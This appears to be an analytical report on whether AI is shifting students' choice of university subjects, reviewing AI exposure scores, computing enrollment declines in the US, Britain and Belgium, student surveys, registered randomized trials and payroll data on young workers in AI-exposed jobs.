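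Mouchel and colleagues repeated the 2023 ratings with seven AI models, assuming that AI can browse the web and use office software. Their main index shows fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings when tasks that need extra software get half credit, but more when only direct exposure counts. So the new ratings differ from the old ones mostly in how they treat the uncertain middle group of tasks.

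The choice of AI model as rater can matter even more than the date. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* describes a comparison of several models that rated the same job information. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent across models. When the researchers linked the ratings to local employment data, higher exposure predicted job losses with one model's ratings and job gains with another's.

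Exposure scores can mislead when they are used in another country, as well as when they are out of date. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that the 2023 ratings describe American occupations as sets of separate tasks, and that these limitations compound one another. A British student who uses the ratings in 2026 has to assume that the job involves the same tasks in Britain as in the United States, and that AI's abilities haven't changed in a way that matters since 2023.

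### What a high score means for a student

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how suitable each task is for reinforcement learning, in which an AI improves by trial and error. Its job scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 scores, but this drops to between 0.38 and 0.43 without physical tasks. Some drop is normal when the remaining jobs are more alike, but it suggests that the scores mainly separate desk work from manual work, a distinction students mostly know already. The scores are least consistent for desk work, which most degrees lead to.

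A low score doesn't guarantee that a job is safe from automation either, because robots can do some of the physical work that language models can't. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or language models could do about 80 percent of US job tasks, measured by working time. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 percent of tasks, and at past rates of price decline it would take 40 years for that share to reach 10 percent. People could therefore keep doing a task for decades after robots become able to do it.

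Even where AI is cheap, its effect on jobs depends on how well it can replace the person and how much more of the product customers want. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives an example in which ten units of software and ten units of an analyst's time produce ten reports. If the software becomes twice as effective, output rises to 13.3 reports when the software and the analyst depend heavily on each other, and to 14.8 when one can easily replace the other.

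The difference is larger when measured by how much of the analyst's time the firm still needs. With the same formula, a firm that wants only ten reports needs 6.7 units of her time if she and the software depend on each other, but 1.8 if the software can easily replace her. If she and the software depend on each other, and reports become cheaper and customers order a third more, she keeps all her hours. An exposure score would be the same in each case.

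Anthropic compared its scores with the US government's projections of job growth to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while the 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. The link is weak, and it is with a forecast rather than actual job numbers. The Economic Innovation Group finds that graduates with the most exposed degrees earn the most. This doesn't show that AI raised their pay, but a student who avoided every degree in the top band would rule out some of the best-paid fields because of a score that doesn't distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them.

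Steele and Cruz suggest averaging several measures so that no single set of assumptions dominates. On the average of five measures, health care jobs offer the best combination of high pay and low exposure. Averaging is sensible, but it can't correct an error that the measures share, and many of them reuse the same 2023 ratings. The average is probably good enough to help a student choose between nursing and accounting. For someone choosing between economics and mechanical engineering, it would be more useful to find out what new graduates in each field do at work and which of those tasks employers have already handed to AI.

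## Enrollment records: which fields are losing and gaining students

Computing degrees are losing students in the United States, Britain and Belgium. Researchers disagree about whether this is part of a wider move away from subjects exposed to AI or is mostly limited to computing.

### Computing and health in the American counts

The National Student Clearinghouse receives records from colleges that enroll about 97 percent of students at American degree-granting institutions eligible for federal aid. In fall 2025, four-year colleges had about 606,000 undergraduates in computer and information sciences (CIS), 8.1 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to the Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Its research center later extended the series in *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Each figure in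 the table is a change from the same term a year earlier.

| Students in CIS | Fall 2025 (final) | Spring 2026 (final) | Fall 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, four-year colleges | −8.1% | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Undergraduates, colleges that award mainly associate degrees and some bachelor's | −3.6% | −9.3% | – |
| Undergraduates, two-year colleges | – | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Graduate students | −14.0% | – | −10.4% |

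The spring figure mostly counts the same students as the one for the previous fall, so it isn't a further loss. The two fall declines are cumulative. Four-year colleges had about 659,000 CIS undergraduates in fall 2024 and would have about 531,000 now if the preliminary figure holds, a loss of nearly a fifth in two years.

Total enrollment changes slowly because it includes students who chose their subject years ago. In a department with 100 students in each of four years, where nobody switches or drops out, the total would shrink by 8.1 percent and then by 12.4 percent if the first smaller class had 68 students and the next had 54. If the second class also had 68, the total would still shrink by 8.8 percent that year, because another class of 100 had graduated. A steady loss of around 9 percent a year can therefore mean that the number of new students has already stopped falling, while a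 loss of 12 percent suggests that it is still falling.

Real students switch majors and drop out, so new classes have probably shrunk less than in this example. But some colleges show the same pattern. Carleton College has 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class, according to MarketWatch (2026). At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, undergraduates in the subject rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025, which is still almost twice the 2015 number.

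Dropouts account for little of the decline in computer science enrollment. The National Student Clearinghouse found that 85.0 percent of computer science bachelor's students who started in fall 2024 were still in college the next fall, compared with 93.1 percent in engineering. Computer science had the lowest rate of the ten largest fields, but the rate was only 1.3 percentage points lower than for computer science students who started in 2022.

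Health majors are growing at every level. In the preliminary fall 2026 data, they gained 6.2 percent at four-year colleges, 4.3 percent at two-year colleges and 2.0 percent among graduate students. About 2.1 million undergraduates were studying health subjects in fall 2025, so 5 percent growth would add roughly 100,000 students, more than CIS is losing.

The counts don't follow individuals, so they don't show that would-be programmers are becoming nurses. Undergraduate health enrollment has now grown for three years, partly as a recovery from the pandemic. Biology and biomedical sciences also gained nearly 23,000 undergraduates at four-year colleges in fall 2025, and undergraduate engineering grew too. Total undergraduate enrollment rose 0.6 percent in fall 2026, so a shortage of students can't explain the losses in computing.

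### Why fall 2025 has several figures

Articles about the decline quote very different numbers for the same term. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that CIS enrollment at four-year institutions fell 8.4 percent in spring 2026, after a 3.6 percent drop in fall 2025. A reader would conclude that the losses had more than doubled within months.

The 3.6 percent and 8.4 percent declines are for different kinds of colleges. In the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), 3.6 percent is the drop at colleges that award mainly associate degrees, the smallest in a range that reaches 14.0 percent for graduate students. The 8.4 percent figure is for four-year colleges, where the decline was 8.1 percent in fall 2025, so it barely changed between the two terms. At the mainly associate colleges, the decline grew from 3.6 to 9.3 percent.

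The Economic Innovation Group reports an 8 percent decline for the same year. This is close to the four-year figure, but it covers undergraduates and graduate students together. By the Clearinghouse's counts, four-year undergraduates and graduate students combined fell from about 880,000 to 796,000, or 9.6 percent. The group's lower figure may reflect smaller losses at other colleges.

Preliminary and final figures also differ in method. The preliminary report, published each October, uses only a panel of colleges that reported their fall enrollment in every year it covers. The final report, published in January, uses all the colleges that sent data and adjusts for those that did not. If colleges outside the panel are losing computing students more slowly than those in it, the preliminary figure will overstate the decline.

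Comparing 8.1 percent with 12.4 percent therefore mixes two methods, and part of the apparent acceleration could disappear in January 2027. But only a very large revision would turn the decline into growth, since all three preliminary CIS figures show losses of more than 10 percent.

### Are students leaving exposed degrees in general?

In June 2026, Goldman Sachs economists compared changes in enrollment with their index of AI displacement risk for each major. They found no significant relationship before the 2024–25 academic year, but in 2025–26 enrollment weakened in the riskier majors. Computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10 percent, while health care and engineering gained about 3 percent on average, Lichtenberg reports.

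According to the bank's note, quoted at length in *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption* (Durden, 2026), majors with both a high displacement risk and weak recent job growth lost just over 1 percent of their students on average, a much smaller drop than in computing. Since that group includes two majors that lost more than 10 percent, the others must have done better on average, and some may have grown. Majors with low risk and strong job growth gained about 3 percent. Because the bank sorted majors by risk and job growth together, students may have been following the job market, whatever they thought about AI.

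The Economic Innovation Group concluded that students are not avoiding exposed degrees. It based this mainly on enrollment in the most exposed group, which had grown 8 percent since 2017. It also plotted each degree's growth between 2024 and 2025 against its exposure score and fitted a straight line.

The line's slope was −17.17, with a standard error of 8.97, so a degree that scored 0.1 higher on the 0-to-1 exposure scale tended to grow about 1.7 percentage points less. The range of slopes consistent with the data runs from about −35 to just above zero. The group is therefore correct to call the result insignificant at the usual 5 percent level, but it narrowly misses that level and is in the same direction as Goldman's. For 2025 at least, the two studies' results differ less than their headlines suggest.

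Light used an event study to compare undergraduate course enrollments before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Before the release, more and less exposed fields at the same college were growing at similar rates. Afterwards the more exposed fields fell behind, and by 2025–26 the gap was 1.5 log points for each standard deviation of exposure. Compared with a field that has 10,000 course enrollments, an otherwise similar field one standard deviation more exposed would have about 150 fewer.

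The effect is statistically significant and has grown each year, but it is small. Part of it comes from English and other writing-heavy fields, which were losing students long before ChatGPT. Light also points out that AI could lower enrollment by making a degree less valuable to employers, but could also raise it by making the coursework easier. His data show only the combined effect.

### How much depends on engineering and on what is counted

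These studies disagree partly because their scores for the same subjects differ, especially for engineering and business. The majors Goldman Sachs rates as riskier include those that lead to jobs in finance, consulting and law.

A hypothetical university has 100 students in computing, 100 in engineering, 300 in business and 200 in health. In one year, computing enrollment falls by 10 percent and enrollment in every other subject grows by 3 percent.

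| Subjects counted as exposed | Change in exposed subjects | Change in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, engineering and business (as in the Economic Innovation Group's scores) | +0.4% | +3% |
| Computing and business (roughly as in Goldman Sachs's index) | −0.3% | +3% |
| Computing alone (closest to Light's scores) | −10% | +3% |

The students' choices are the same in every row, but a researcher using the first definition would report that exposed degrees are still growing, while one using the last would report a collapse.

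The results also depend on what each source counts. Goldman Sachs counted undergraduates at four-year colleges, while the Economic Innovation Group also included graduate students, whose numbers in computing fell fastest in 2025 and who face different pressures. Light counted seats in courses, so a student who takes four courses counts four times, and a psychology student who takes one programming course counts once toward computing.

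Counting only majors can hide a real shift, because it misses students who study AI while majoring in something else. Fortune (2026) describes a psychology major at Virginia Commonwealth University who is minoring in AI with no background in coding. Professors at many campuses told the magazine that they were busier than ever teaching AI to students from other majors.

Enrollment in computer science courses at Williams College has also fallen, from 881 in 2024 to 645 by 2026, after rising from 286 in 2011. This was mostly because fewer students took the introductory courses. Future majors start in those courses, so the number of majors will probably keep falling for a while.

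### Applications in Britain and enrollment in Belgium

Applications are a third measure, and they can rise while enrollment falls. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that applications for degrees exposed to AI automation were increasing. British data from UCAS fit that report if computing is excluded.

By the end of June 2026, engineering and technology had received 16.3 percent more applications than a year earlier, mathematics 11 percent more, social sciences 9.8 percent more and law 8.7 percent more, according to *What to expect for results day and Clearing 2026* (Smart and Richards, 2026). The number of applicants rose by 4.6 percent, so all four subjects became more popular, and applications did not rise just because there were more school-leavers. Goldman Sachs would put law in its riskier group, and Light rates social science courses as highly exposed.

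Jordan and Grant (2026) reported for UCAS in *30 June Deadline 2026* that computing had the largest drop in applications of any subject group, with 10,210 fewer than in 2025. Engineering gained 38,260, so counting both subjects as exposed to AI automation would turn a loss of about 10,000 into a gain of about 28,000. Applications to the two subjects moved in opposite directions even though both are technical and are supposed to lead to well-paid work.

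The drop was larger at the January deadline, when computing was 13,960 applications behind, according to UCAS. Only about 2 percent of British 18-year-old applicants apply between January and June, compared with a third of those over 21. Older or foreign applicants probably closed some of the gap, which would mean school-leavers are the ones turning away from computing.

Applications exaggerate changes in the number of students, because each person can apply to five courses but take up only one place. On results day in August 2026, universities had accepted 14 percent more students in engineering and technology than a year earlier, 6 percent more in social sciences and 5 percent more in law, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. All three increases were smaller than the growth in applications. The total number accepted rose from 439,180 to 446,690, according to Times Higher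 Education's *Elite universities increase share as record numbers progress to HE* (2026). But computing shrank overall for the second year in a row, with a 7 percent drop among British 18-year-olds, according to Pettifer, who writes for BCS, the British professional body for computing.

The decline follows a rise that people also attributed to AI. In 2023, applications to computing courses from British 18-year-olds rose by 9.5 percent to 94,870, and the head of UCAS suggested that ChatGPT was inspiring them, according to Decision Marketing's *ChatGPT fuels rise in students on computing courses*. In 2025, applications for computing degrees fell by 10 percent after five years of growth, according to The Independent's *University applications for AI degrees rise 15%, data shows* (2025). By 2026 they were 14.2 percent below their 2024 level, according to the advisory firm QMPF. If these figures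 are comparable, the decline slowed to about 5 percent in 2026.

In Britain, the decline in new applicants may already be slowing, while total American enrollment is falling faster. The two trends could be consistent, because total enrollment keeps falling for several years after the number of new students steadies.

Younger pupils are also losing interest in computing. Kenney (2026) reported in *GCSE computing entries drop by 10,000 in two years* that over 10,000 fewer students sat the computing GCSE, an exam taken at about 16, than two years earlier. Pupils usually choose their GCSE subjects about two years before the exam, so the class of 2026 mostly decided in 2024 and would reach university in 2028. Entries for French also fell sharply, though, so some of the change may have nothing to do with AI.

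British students don't seem to be avoiding writing-based subjects in general, even though writing is one of the tasks language models do best. Enrollment in history and the social sciences rose slightly, while languages and creative arts continued to fall, according to student loan data reported in Times Higher Education's *Humanities enrolments teeter, loan data reveals* (2026). Vocational subjects also grew.

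Computing enrollment is falling in Belgium, as it is in Britain and the United States. At most Belgian universities, enrollment in information technology programs is down 10 to 60 percent this year, according to The Brussels Times' *New enrolments for Belgian IT degrees plummet amid student AI fears* (2026). At AP University of Applied Sciences and Arts, enrollment fell 40 percent in the short programming degree and 10 percent in the bachelor's degree in applied informatics, which is less narrowly focused on writing code. Percentages this large can come from small programs, and the newspaper gives no national total.

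### Other explanations for the drop in computing

Students may be responding to layoffs at technology companies more than to AI. Enrollment in Stanford's computer science major fell by roughly 10 percent last year, and Mehran Sahami, who chairs the department, told MarketWatch that layoffs and AI were both causes. The number of Dartmouth students declaring the major peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and enrollment at Grinnell College peaked in 2022. AI can't have started the decline at Dartmouth, though it may have deepened it.

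Computing is losing applicants, but mathematics and law are gaining them in Britain, and data science is growing in the United States. This fits the layoffs explanation better than the idea that students are avoiding every subject AI might affect. It also fits a narrower fear that AI will write code, which wouldn't put students off law.

The two causes are difficult to separate because companies have linked them. Wim Casteels, who coordinates IT and AI programs at AP, told The Brussels Times that news of layoffs, which employers have blamed on AI, naturally worries prospective students. He called the link to enrollment plausible but said it was an assumption. Belgium still has a shortage of computer engineers, according to the same article, so Belgian students may be reacting to news from abroad as much as to the local job market. However, the country's technology industry federation confirms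 that there are fewer junior positions.

Tighter visa rules could explain part of the drop among graduate students. The number of foreign graduate students in the United States fell by 5.9 percent, or about 10,000 across all fields, in fall 2025, after years of growth. Computer and information sciences lost about 31,000 graduate students that term. Visas therefore account for only a minority of that loss, unless other fields gained many foreign students while computing lost them, or colleges record foreign status incompletely.

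Visas can't explain the undergraduate decline in fall 2025, because the number of foreign undergraduates rose 3.2 percent that term. The graduate decline does affect comparisons between studies, because those that count graduate students, such as the Economic Innovation Group's, include some losses that have little to do with what Americans think about AI.

Nursing programs have too few places, as Lichtenberg notes, so more students probably want to study nursing than the enrollment figures show. Computer science departments also had too few places during the boom, but Mark Hopkins, who chairs the department at Williams, told MarketWatch that his department no longer has to turn away so many students from its introductory courses.

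When a department has a waiting list, a drop in demand shortens the list before it reduces enrollment. Interest in computing therefore probably began falling earlier than enrollment and has fallen further. A lack of places can't explain the decline now, because many departments hired heavily during the boom and have more instructors than they need.

The last possibility is that students are moving to newer technical degrees that the CIS figures leave out. Data science and data analytics, which the federal classification added as separate subjects in 2020, had nearly 80,000 students by fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. But that total built up over five years, and CIS lost about 84,000 four-year undergraduates and graduate students in the year to fall 2025, so growth in these fields can explain some of the loss but far from all of it.

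Students switching from computer science to cybersecurity or AI would explain even less of the decline. The federal classification places most of those degrees within CIS, so switching to one of them doesn't change the CIS total. Nearly every major group within CIS lost students in spring 2026.

According to BCS, the number of UK students starting an undergraduate degree in AI rose 42 percent in 2025 to 1,165, but they made up only 4 percent of new computing students. The total number of new computing students fell 3 percent, to 31,670.

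Counts that include postgraduates are higher. In 2024–25, 10,825 students were taking AI courses at British universities, 19 percent more than a year earlier, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Flexibility needed’ to keep AI degrees relevant as demand soars* (2026). More than half were from abroad, and two-thirds were on taught postgraduate courses, so the growth of these degrees is weak evidence of what British school-leavers choose instead of computer science.

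### Comparison with the dot-com crash

The dot-com crash eventually cut the yearly number of bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences by 36 percent. Light finds that in 2025–26 computer science's share of course enrollments fell for the first time in about twenty years, but by much less than in the early 2000s. His data stop before the larger losses of fall 2026.

Four-year colleges have lost nearly a fifth of their CIS students in two years, if the preliminary data hold. If enrollment kept shrinking by 12.4 percent a year, it would be 38 percent below its 2024 level by fall 2028, a decline about as large as the earlier one. However, there is no particular reason to expect the rate to stay the same. Enrollment and degrees are also different measures, and degrees fall later because the large classes that started before 2024 are still graduating.

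Amy Csizmar Dalal, the chair of computer science at Carleton, expects the field to recover as it did after the dot-com crash. She told MarketWatch that she was surprised by how enthusiastic this year's new students were. The earlier recovery may be a poor guide, though. The crash ended many companies' funding but didn't reduce the number of people needed to write a given program, so demand for programmers returned with investment. AI agents can now do much of the coding that junior programmers used to do, so more spending on software may not bring back as many of those jobs.

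Computing is also shrinking from a much higher peak than it reached in the dot-com boom. A 36 percent decline from the 2022–23 total would still leave about 72,000 bachelor's degrees a year, more than at that earlier peak.

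## Surveys and experiments on why students change their plans

Colleges record which subject a student leaves, but not why, so pollsters have asked students. The most widely quoted figures come from the polling company Gallup and Lumina Foundation, an education nonprofit.

### What students told Gallup

Gallup surveyed 3,801 students online in October 2025, including 2,368 working toward a bachelor's degree and 1,433 working toward an associate degree, which usually takes two years. According to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42 percent of the bachelor's students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Of all the students surveyed, 16 percent said they had already changed.

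The table adds figures from Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* and Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*. Gallup's figures for actual changes by field cover only the two highest groups.

| Students | Have thought about changing because of AI | Have changed because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 16% |
| Bachelor's | 42% | 13% |
| Associate | 56% | 19% |
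| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Now in vocational programs | 71% | 26% |
| Now in technology | 70% | 25% |
| Now in business | 54% | – |
| Now in humanities | 54% | – |
| Now in engineering | 52% | – |
| Now in health care | 34% | – |
| Now in natural sciences | 34% | – |

The last column groups students by their current subject. The 25 percent for technology are current technology students who changed major at some point because of AI, so they either came from another field or moved between two technology majors. Students who left technology appear under their new subject.

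Gallup's summary does not list the subjects the students left. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that 26 percent of those who changed went into the social sciences, 17 percent into business and 13 percent into technology. These numbers fit the table. If 13 percent of the 16 percent who changed are now in technology, they are about 2 percent of all students. If they also make up a quarter of technology students, then technology students are about 8 percent of the sample, a plausible share.

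Without the number of students who left technology, we can't tell whether the field gained or lost students overall. Courtney Brown, a vice president at Lumina, told Business Insider that some students are moving into technology because they see opportunity in AI, while others are leaving because they fear disruption. The social sciences were the top destination, even though Light rates them among the most exposed fields, so students who move there because of AI are probably not basing their choice on exposure scores.

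The vocational figures are harder to interpret. Zhang and Johnson point out in *AI has students rethinking their majors* that many young people consider trades such as welding fairly safe from AI, so it makes sense that people who changed plans over AI would end up there. But 71 percent of vocational students have thought seriously about leaving because of AI. Some may be unsure about their choice in general, and others may agree with whatever a question suggests.

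### Why 16 percent is hard to square with enrollment

Most enrollment changes outside computing are modest. If one student in six had changed major because of AI, the records should show large shifts between subjects.

Surveys can find many more students changing majors because of AI than enrollment totals suggest, partly because moves in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a college has 100 computing students, and because of AI 25 leave and 17 others join. A survey would count 42 students who changed major because of AI, but the department would shrink by only 8 percent, about the decline four-year colleges recorded for computing in fall 2025.

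Some changes of major don't show up in enrollment totals. Fortune (2026) describes a student named Timperman who switched from business analytics to marketing because she wanted to build interpersonal skills that AI can't replace, though she is keeping analytics as a minor. If both subjects belong to the same business school, her switch didn't change its enrollment.

The other problem is that students may say they switched "because of" AI when other reasons mattered more. Even before chatbots, about a third of bachelor's students changed major within three years, so many of Gallup's 16 percent would probably have switched anyway. Because Gallup asked specifically about AI, a student who left computing after failing calculus, but had also read gloomy articles about AI, could honestly say yes.

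Another poll makes this explanation more likely. Axios' *The big college major rethink* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 students by Superhuman (formerly Grammarly), in which 22 percent said they had changed their major or concentration because of concerns about the job market. That question covers all worries about jobs, including low pay and layoffs. If both polls were right, AI would be behind nearly three-quarters of all job-related changes (16 out of 22). Differences between the samples may explain this high share, but it seems more likely that people overstate whichever cause the pollster names.

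Gallup also recruited its respondents from an online panel of people who had volunteered to take surveys. Weighting can correct for age or sex, but not for volunteers being more interested in AI, or more anxious, than other students. The sample covers ages 18 to 59, so it includes people whose situations are very different from that of a 19-year-old choosing a major.

The poll is still useful. The differences between groups are large, and a general tendency to say yes wouldn't obviously explain why men are so much more likely than women to report a change. But 16 percent is better read as the share of students who connect a change of major with AI than as the share who changed because of AI. Gallup says that AI is "not yet the primary driver" of these decisions. In Gallup's wider study, *Valued but Out of Reach* (2026), 67 percent of current students called expected job opportunities very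 important to staying enrolled, so AI probably matters to most of them through what they think it will do to jobs.

About 12 percent of the students in Gallup's poll said concern about AI's effect on the job market was an important reason for enrolling in college.

### Later polls

In August 2026, CNBC and SurveyMonkey asked students similar questions. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reports that 31 percent had changed their career plans because of AI, 39 percent had considered switching major, and 24 percent had changed which jobs or companies they were applying to. These groups presumably overlap. The 39 percent is lower than Gallup's 47 percent, but the questions and samples were different, so the gap isn't evidence that students became less worried.

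Far more students may change their career plans than their major. An accounting student who no longer wants to do routine bookkeeping can aim to work in tax advice instead without changing degrees.

About 70 percent of students see AI as a threat to their job prospects, according to Fortune. But when Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates between June and September for *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, 84 percent said AI was changing the nature of jobs in the field they hoped to enter rather than eliminating them.

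These answers are compatible, since someone can expect the legal profession to survive and still expect law firms to hire fewer beginners. Dartmouth students also have better prospects than most, and 26 percent of respondents were international students, twice their share of the college. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon also surveyed 1,003 students at other US colleges, but the 84 percent figure covers only Dartmouth.

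### Computing students in the Netherlands and Canada

The polls cover students of every subject, so they contain little detail on computing, where the losses are largest. For *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues surveyed 410 students in computing courses at 23 Dutch high schools, vocational colleges and research universities. They asked the high-school students whether the rise of generative AI had influenced their decision about studying computer science or a related subject. Of the 80 who answered, 11 percent said it had made them keener, 10 percent said it had put them off, and 79 percent said it had made no difference.

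That is about nine students against eight. With so few, the true share whom AI put off could easily be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. All the students surveyed had already chosen Informatics as an elective, so the survey missed anyone whom AI had put off computing earlier.

The more useful figure may be the 22 students (27.5 percent) who had once considered a computing degree but no longer did. At least 14 of them had dropped the idea for another reason, since eight students said AI had put them off. The survey took place in 2025, though, and AI has become much better at programming since then.

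Students who had already committed to computing were more worried. About 59 percent of those at research universities and 50 percent of those at vocational colleges said they were worried about generative AI, compared with 36 percent in high school. One university student said the constant improvement of AI "makes me feel like I'm studying in a risky field."

Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) looked at this worry in more detail at the University of Toronto in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 28 computer science students and interviewed 25 of them for about 15 minutes each. Students rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Average agreement was 4.54 for feeling stressed or anxious about their careers because of AI, 4.82 for learning or wanting to learn new skills in their field because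 of it, and only 3.21 for having left or considered leaving a field of study.

So these students were moderately anxious, and most were adapting without leaving computer science. In the interviews, 13 of the 25 said AI had discouraged them from software engineering or development jobs. Some were taking AI courses instead, including one who said they would "probably not be doing the AI focus" otherwise. Others added a second subject such as biology, economics or physics. One took up physics partly to work in quantum computing, which they thought would be harder to replace with AI. Several saw graduate school as a fallback if they couldn't find a job.

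A student who stays in computer science but swaps software design for machine learning will graduate with different skills. Farooqi and colleagues suggest that students will take fewer software design courses, which would give employers even more reason to automate that work. Such a shift could matter for oversight expertise, but their survey gives the prediction little support. The statement about deciding against courses because of AI had the lowest score, 2.61.

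Six of the seven international students described extra pressure because they needed a job to become permanent residents of Canada. If AI took entry-level jobs, they might have to leave the country.

Farooqi and colleagues recruited students through flyers in a computer science building and through other participants, so students with something to say about AI and jobs were more likely to volunteer. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how students respond to worries about AI and jobs, but weak evidence of how many students have those worries.

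### Experiments that change what students believe

Unlike polls and interviews, a randomized experiment can separate students who changed plans because of AI from those who would have changed anyway. Researchers give information about jobs to a random half of a group, give the other half something irrelevant, and compare what the two halves do.

Economists were running experiments like this before the current worries about AI, because students often have wrong ideas about where degrees lead. Economists compared survey answers from millions of American first-years with government data on the same cohorts and found that two to four times as many students expected to become doctors, counselors or journalists as did. Far fewer expected to teach or work in business than ended up doing so. In experiments with first-year students, correcting their beliefs about jobs changed which majors they intended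 to choose.

One of these experiments took place at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles. First-year students stated how likely they were to major in each group of subjects, then gave their beliefs about pay, employment, course difficulty and several other features. The researchers provided information on these features in stages to see which kinds changed the probabilities. Asking for probabilities picks up changes that a poll misses. For example, a student whose chance of majoring in computing falls from 40 to 30 percent after reading about AI would truthfully tell Gallup that she hasn't changed major.

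The way information reaches students also matters. In another experiment, researchers only emailed students figures on earnings and related jobs, and this had no effect on what they chose. An alarming article about AI may be more like that email than like an experiment in which students work through their beliefs.

### Trials of AI information registered in 2026

Several teams are running similar experiments with information about AI. They have entered their plans in the American Economic Association's registry, where researchers record what they will measure before they have results. The registry lists all the trials below as in development, so there are no findings yet.

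*Adapting to AI* (Chuan et al., 2026) describes the most ambitious experiment, which is led from Michigan State University and is planned to include 3,000 undergraduates at a large state university. About half will explore an interactive chart that ranks occupations by their exposure to generative AI and can then question a chatbot that draws on research about AI and jobs. The control group will get a chart of the same occupations sorted by first letter and a chatbot that gives ordinary career information. This is a good control because both groups think about careers and use a chatbot, and only the AI content differs.

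The researchers will ask students about their beliefs and plans before and after, and link the answers to university records of courses, declared majors and graduation, and later to jobs. The trial is due to run until 2036 and should therefore show whether students who say they will change their plans actually do, which a poll cannot show.

The experiment by Chuan et al. may be too small to detect changes in a single major. They expect to detect effects as small as 0.072 standard deviations. If 10 percent of students would normally major in computing, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the smallest detectable change is 0.072 × 0.3, or about 2 percentage points. More than a fifth of would-be computing students would have to choose something else. A simple comparison of two groups of 1,500 would need a change of about 3 points to have the usual 80 percent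 chance of detecting it. Using students' earlier answers to reduce noise should help, but a single session about AI would still have to be very persuasive to show up in the records for one major.

A Danish trial tests how students interpret AI exposure rankings. Cullen et al. (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, are inviting more than 100,000 young adults who are about to finish high school or did so in the past three years. Each participant reads either that exposure to AI may improve job opportunities or that it may worsen them. Half of each group also sees estimates of how many tasks AI can already do on its own in the two fields they are considering.

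Someone torn between gardening and economics may learn that gardening is less exposed than they thought. If that pushes readers of the gloomy account toward gardening but not readers of the hopeful one, it would suggest that the account matters more than the exposure figure. Because every participant reads one of the two accounts, the trial can compare their effects with each other but not with the effect of reading neither. The researchers hope to link the answers to actual applications and enrollment.

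Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, are running a smaller trial with about 1,500 students in two Chinese high schools. They assign half of 40 classrooms to material about AI's effects on occupations and the other half to general advice on choosing a major. Assigning whole classrooms makes it less likely that students in different groups will share the information they receive. The outcomes they will measure include whether students change their first choice of subject and whether they expect AI to replace or complement people in that field.

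Assigning whole classrooms instead of individual students makes the trial's estimates less precise, because classmates tend to resemble each other. With about 38 students in a class, if only 5 percent of the variation in answers lies between classes, the 1,500 students provide about as much information as 530 students assigned individually. The trial also measures intentions right after the reading, when the effect is probably strongest.

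*Labor-Market Information and College Major Intentions* (2026), a trial by researchers at Stockholm, Michigan and Stanford, gives undergraduates general information about labor-market outcomes. It could be a useful comparison, since news about AI may turn out to change students' plans no more than ordinary facts about jobs do.

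## Hiring data and what employers say about graduates

Students who leave a subject because of AI expect employers to want fewer beginners in it soon. Payroll records are the most direct way to check this, because they show how many people firms employ rather than what employers say they plan to do.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms that employ more than 26 million people. The three Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025 and have since extended it to June 2026. They kept only firms that appear in the records throughout, matched job titles to occupations, and sorted the occupations into five groups using the 2023 exposure ratings.

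Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in each set of occupations started at 100, it ended at 89 in the exposed ones and 110 in the rest, which is the 19 percent gap the economists report. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, and total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent, so AI has not caused widespread job losses.

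Growth in the less exposed groups did not fully make up for the decline in the two most exposed groups. Of every 1,000 young workers in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed groups. By June 2026, those two groups had about 63 fewer workers, and the other groups had about 43 more.

The study's main figure has gone from 13 to 16 to 19 percent, but the 19 percent was calculated differently and can't be compared directly with the earlier two. The 13 and 16 percent came from comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month. If an insurer loses customers and stops hiring, it ends up with fewer young claims clerks and fewer young drivers. The within-firm comparison excludes that shared drop and shows a decline only if the insurer cuts back more on clerks than on drivers. The 19 percent is a plain comparison of totals. By that measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so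 it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

The economists have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, which changed the within-firm estimates more than the estimates that don't compare workers within the same firm. The within-firm results still point to a decline, but how precise they are depends on the sample. This weakens the study, because the within-firm comparison was its main protection against mistaking the troubles of struggling firms for an effect of AI on the young people in AI-exposed jobs there.

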